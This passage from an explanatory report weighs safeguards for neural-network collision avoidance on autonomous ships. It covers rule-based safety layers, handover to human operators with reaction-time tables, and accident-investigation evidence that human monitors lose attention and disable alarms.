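The assumption that the layer misses only 1 failure in 100 is untested here. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a layer cut failures from 16.4% to 6.4%, so about four in ten remained. Pham and colleagues' layer did much better, leaving very roughly one collision in 15 or 20 in crowded anchorages. Traffic in both tests was much denser than most real traffic, in which a layer might miss fewer failures. But if a layer missed four failures in ten, a network with 99% accuracy would collide in about 1 of 250 candidates, even without counting common causes separately.

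Testing the layer and the network separately avoids the 30,000 candidates needed to prove a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. In that case, about 300 clean tests of each would support a failure rate of 1 in 100 for both, and the two rates could be multiplied. Without assuming independence, a developer has to test the layer on the network's own failures. Showing that the layer catches 99% of them takes about 300 failures, and a network that fails 1 time in 100 needs 30,000 candidates to produce that many. A simulator can run these overnight, but it covers only the causes of failure that somebody has put into it.

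The layer can also cause collisions or groundings. In the earlier encounter with ship D, A had a shoal close to starboard and needed to hold its course and slow down. A layer like Krasowski and Althoff's, which has no shoals in its model, would force A to turn to starboard and run aground. If a layer causes an accident in even 1 in 10,000 encounters that would otherwise have ended safely, its accident rate from those encounters alone would equal the average crew's collision rate.

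Still, a safety layer makes the safety case easier. It can be a fairly short program that defines which manoeuvres are forbidden, and an inspector can read it. If the layer is good enough, the inspector needs to know much less about the network's millions of possible responses.

### Handing over to a person

The other possible safeguard is a person, whom the MASS Code requires anyway. *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an AI system should recognise when it is near its limits and alert an operator in time to take over, so that it does not have to handle every situation itself. Triggers could include high uncertainty in the network's output, a close encounter or heavy traffic. If nobody can take over, the ship goes into a safe state.

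They would make the alert automatic because the software will handle the ship most of the time, and an operator can't be relied on to stay attentive enough to notice when it no longer can. They think rule-based software is probably best for deciding when to hand over, and that neural networks are more suitable for detecting and classifying objects. Their paper is a proposal and reports no test of such a handover.

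A network's own confidence is a poor trigger for calling the operator, because it can rise in situations unlike anything in training. A common alternative is to train several networks separately and compare their outputs. If four output a turn to starboard and the fifth a turn to port, the software calls the operator. This catches cases where the training data didn't determine the answer, but all five networks may make the same mistake if they were trained on the same data.

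Even a good trigger can produce mostly false alarms. The illustrative ship in the 20-mile channel has 133 meetings and ten collision candidates a year. If its network fails in 1 of 100 candidates, and the trigger catches 99% of those failures but also goes off in 5% of all other meetings, the operator would get about seven alerts a year. Only one alert in 68 would be for a real failure, or about one every ten years on average.

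After an alert, the operator needs time to find out which ships are nearby, what they are doing and what the network has already ordered. The next table gives the distances if this takes one minute and if it takes three. In the crossing encounter, the operator then turns A 30 degrees to starboard. The distances are calculated as if the turn were instant.

| Time left before the collision | Distance if the operator needs 1 minute | Distance if the operator needs 3 minutes |
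|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.66 nautical miles | 0.51 nautical miles |
| 5 minutes | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 2 minutes | 0.07 | Collision |

An alert ten minutes ahead gives either a quick or a slow operator enough time. With two minutes' warning, even the quick operator passes B at about 140 metres, less than the length of many freighters. A real ship would barely have begun to turn in that time. Handover can therefore work for problems that software detects early, such as fog or a failed sensor, but it is nearly useless if the network first goes wrong at close range.

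Murray and colleagues hope that explanations will shorten the delay, for instance a heat map of the parts of a camera image that led the network to classify an object as a buoy. They also warn that a poorly designed explanation gives operators more information they don't understand. An operator with two minutes left probably needs the other ships' positions and predicted tracks more than an account of the network's reasoning.

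### How well people monitor

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) doubts that people are suited to watching a system that usually works. In a statement from its annual report for 2024, reproduced in IIMS's *UK MAIB Annual Report 2024 published*, the MAIB said that "humans do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if they have too little stimulation. According to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), the MAIB also said in that report that people can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of a problem.

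MAIB based this on several recent collisions, including the 2025 collision between the container ship *Solong* and the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate*. MAIB's interim findings suggest that neither ship had a dedicated lookout in patchy conditions, according to the BBC's *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash*.

Crews also switch off devices meant to keep them attentive. Since 2009, ships have had to carry an alarm that detects when the officer on the bridge has stopped responding. MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) covers 81 investigations completed since then into collisions, groundings and contacts. In 20 of them, the officer was alone on watch at night or in poor visibility, someone had disabled the alarm, or both.

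Frequent alerts have a similar effect. *ECDIS application and usability*, a joint study by the Danish investigators (DMAIB) and MAIB, found that officers using electronic charts responded to alerts routinely and passively because there were so many and they seemed irrelevant. Accident investigations had also found alarms disabled. The study was qualitative, but MAIB reports that it included interviews with 155 users and observations on 31 ships.

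This evidence comes from ships' bridges, and much of it comes from accidents, which leave out the officers who monitored well. Officers often watch an autopilot for hours, and crews still resolve nearly all collision candidates. But these officers decide for themselves when to give way. A supervisor of a good network would almost never have to make that decision, and would get even less practice as the network improved.

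A control centre could do better in some respects, because it can rotate its staff, have a second person check the first and give operators regular simulator practice. Traffic controllers ashore, such as those in Finland, already show that outside help can work, but it has to come at the right time. *Collision between the bulk carrier Polesie and the general cargo ship Verity*, MAIB's report on an accident that sank *Verity* and killed five people, lists the timing and content of traffic controllers' interventions among the safety issues.

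Kalevi Tervo of ABB, which develops autonomous ship technology, told MarineLink that an electronic lookout is most useful when little changes, such as in good weather on the open sea. People also get bored at those times. He suggests that the bridge could then be unattended under certain conditions. ABB would benefit from that, but the division of work makes sense because people would be on watch when there is something for them to do.

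### Does a weak supervisor help or harm?

One side of this dispute holds that a supervisor who fails when needed is worse than none, because everyone else relies on that person. A developer who assumes that the supervisor will catch 99 of 100 failures might accept a network that fails in 1 of 100 candidates. If the supervisor catches only half, the ship collides in 1 of 200 candidates, 50 times as often as with an average crew. A developer who expected no help would have had to build a better network or add a safety layer.

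The argument for keeping this operator is that removing them would double the collisions, to 1 in 100. A person can also notice situations the designers didn't anticipate, such as a long tow or a fast boat that keeps forcing the ship to turn. In those cases the operator is a partly independent check even when using the network's cameras, because a person interprets the images differently.

The first argument is right about how much credit a supervisor should get when an authority sets the required accuracy, and the second is right about whether to have one. It seems sensible to keep the supervisor but require the network and its safety layer to meet the standard on their own. An owner who wants credit for the supervisor should have to measure how many failures the operators catch in time, for example by inserting simulated ones into ordinary shifts without warning.

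Such a test should also count harmful interventions. If operators wrongly override the system in 1 in 100 candidates and a tenth of those overrides end in a collision, the overrides add one collision per 1,000 candidates. That is ten times the average crew's rate, so a poorly prepared supervisor could make a very good system worse.

### Who decides inside a safety layer?

A network with an effective safety layer is by definition not the sole decision maker, and in Krasowski and Althoff's system it often decides very little. When the ship must give way in a crossing, the safety layer requires it to turn to starboard by at least 20 degrees. Only the two fastest of the three starboard turn rates achieve this in the required time, so the network mainly chooses between those two.

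The training runs show that avoiding collisions depended little on the network. The policy protected by the safety layer had no collisions at any point in training, even at the start, when an untrained network chooses actions more or less at random. Over the next three million steps, it mostly learned how to reach its destination within the layer's limits.

The safety layer and its sensors, rather than the network, must therefore meet the accuracy required for safety. This is an advantage when the layer is simple enough to inspect and has its own sensors. If the layer and the network share a tracker that misses a kayak, the layer will approve whatever the network chooses, leaving the network as the sole decision maker for that encounter.
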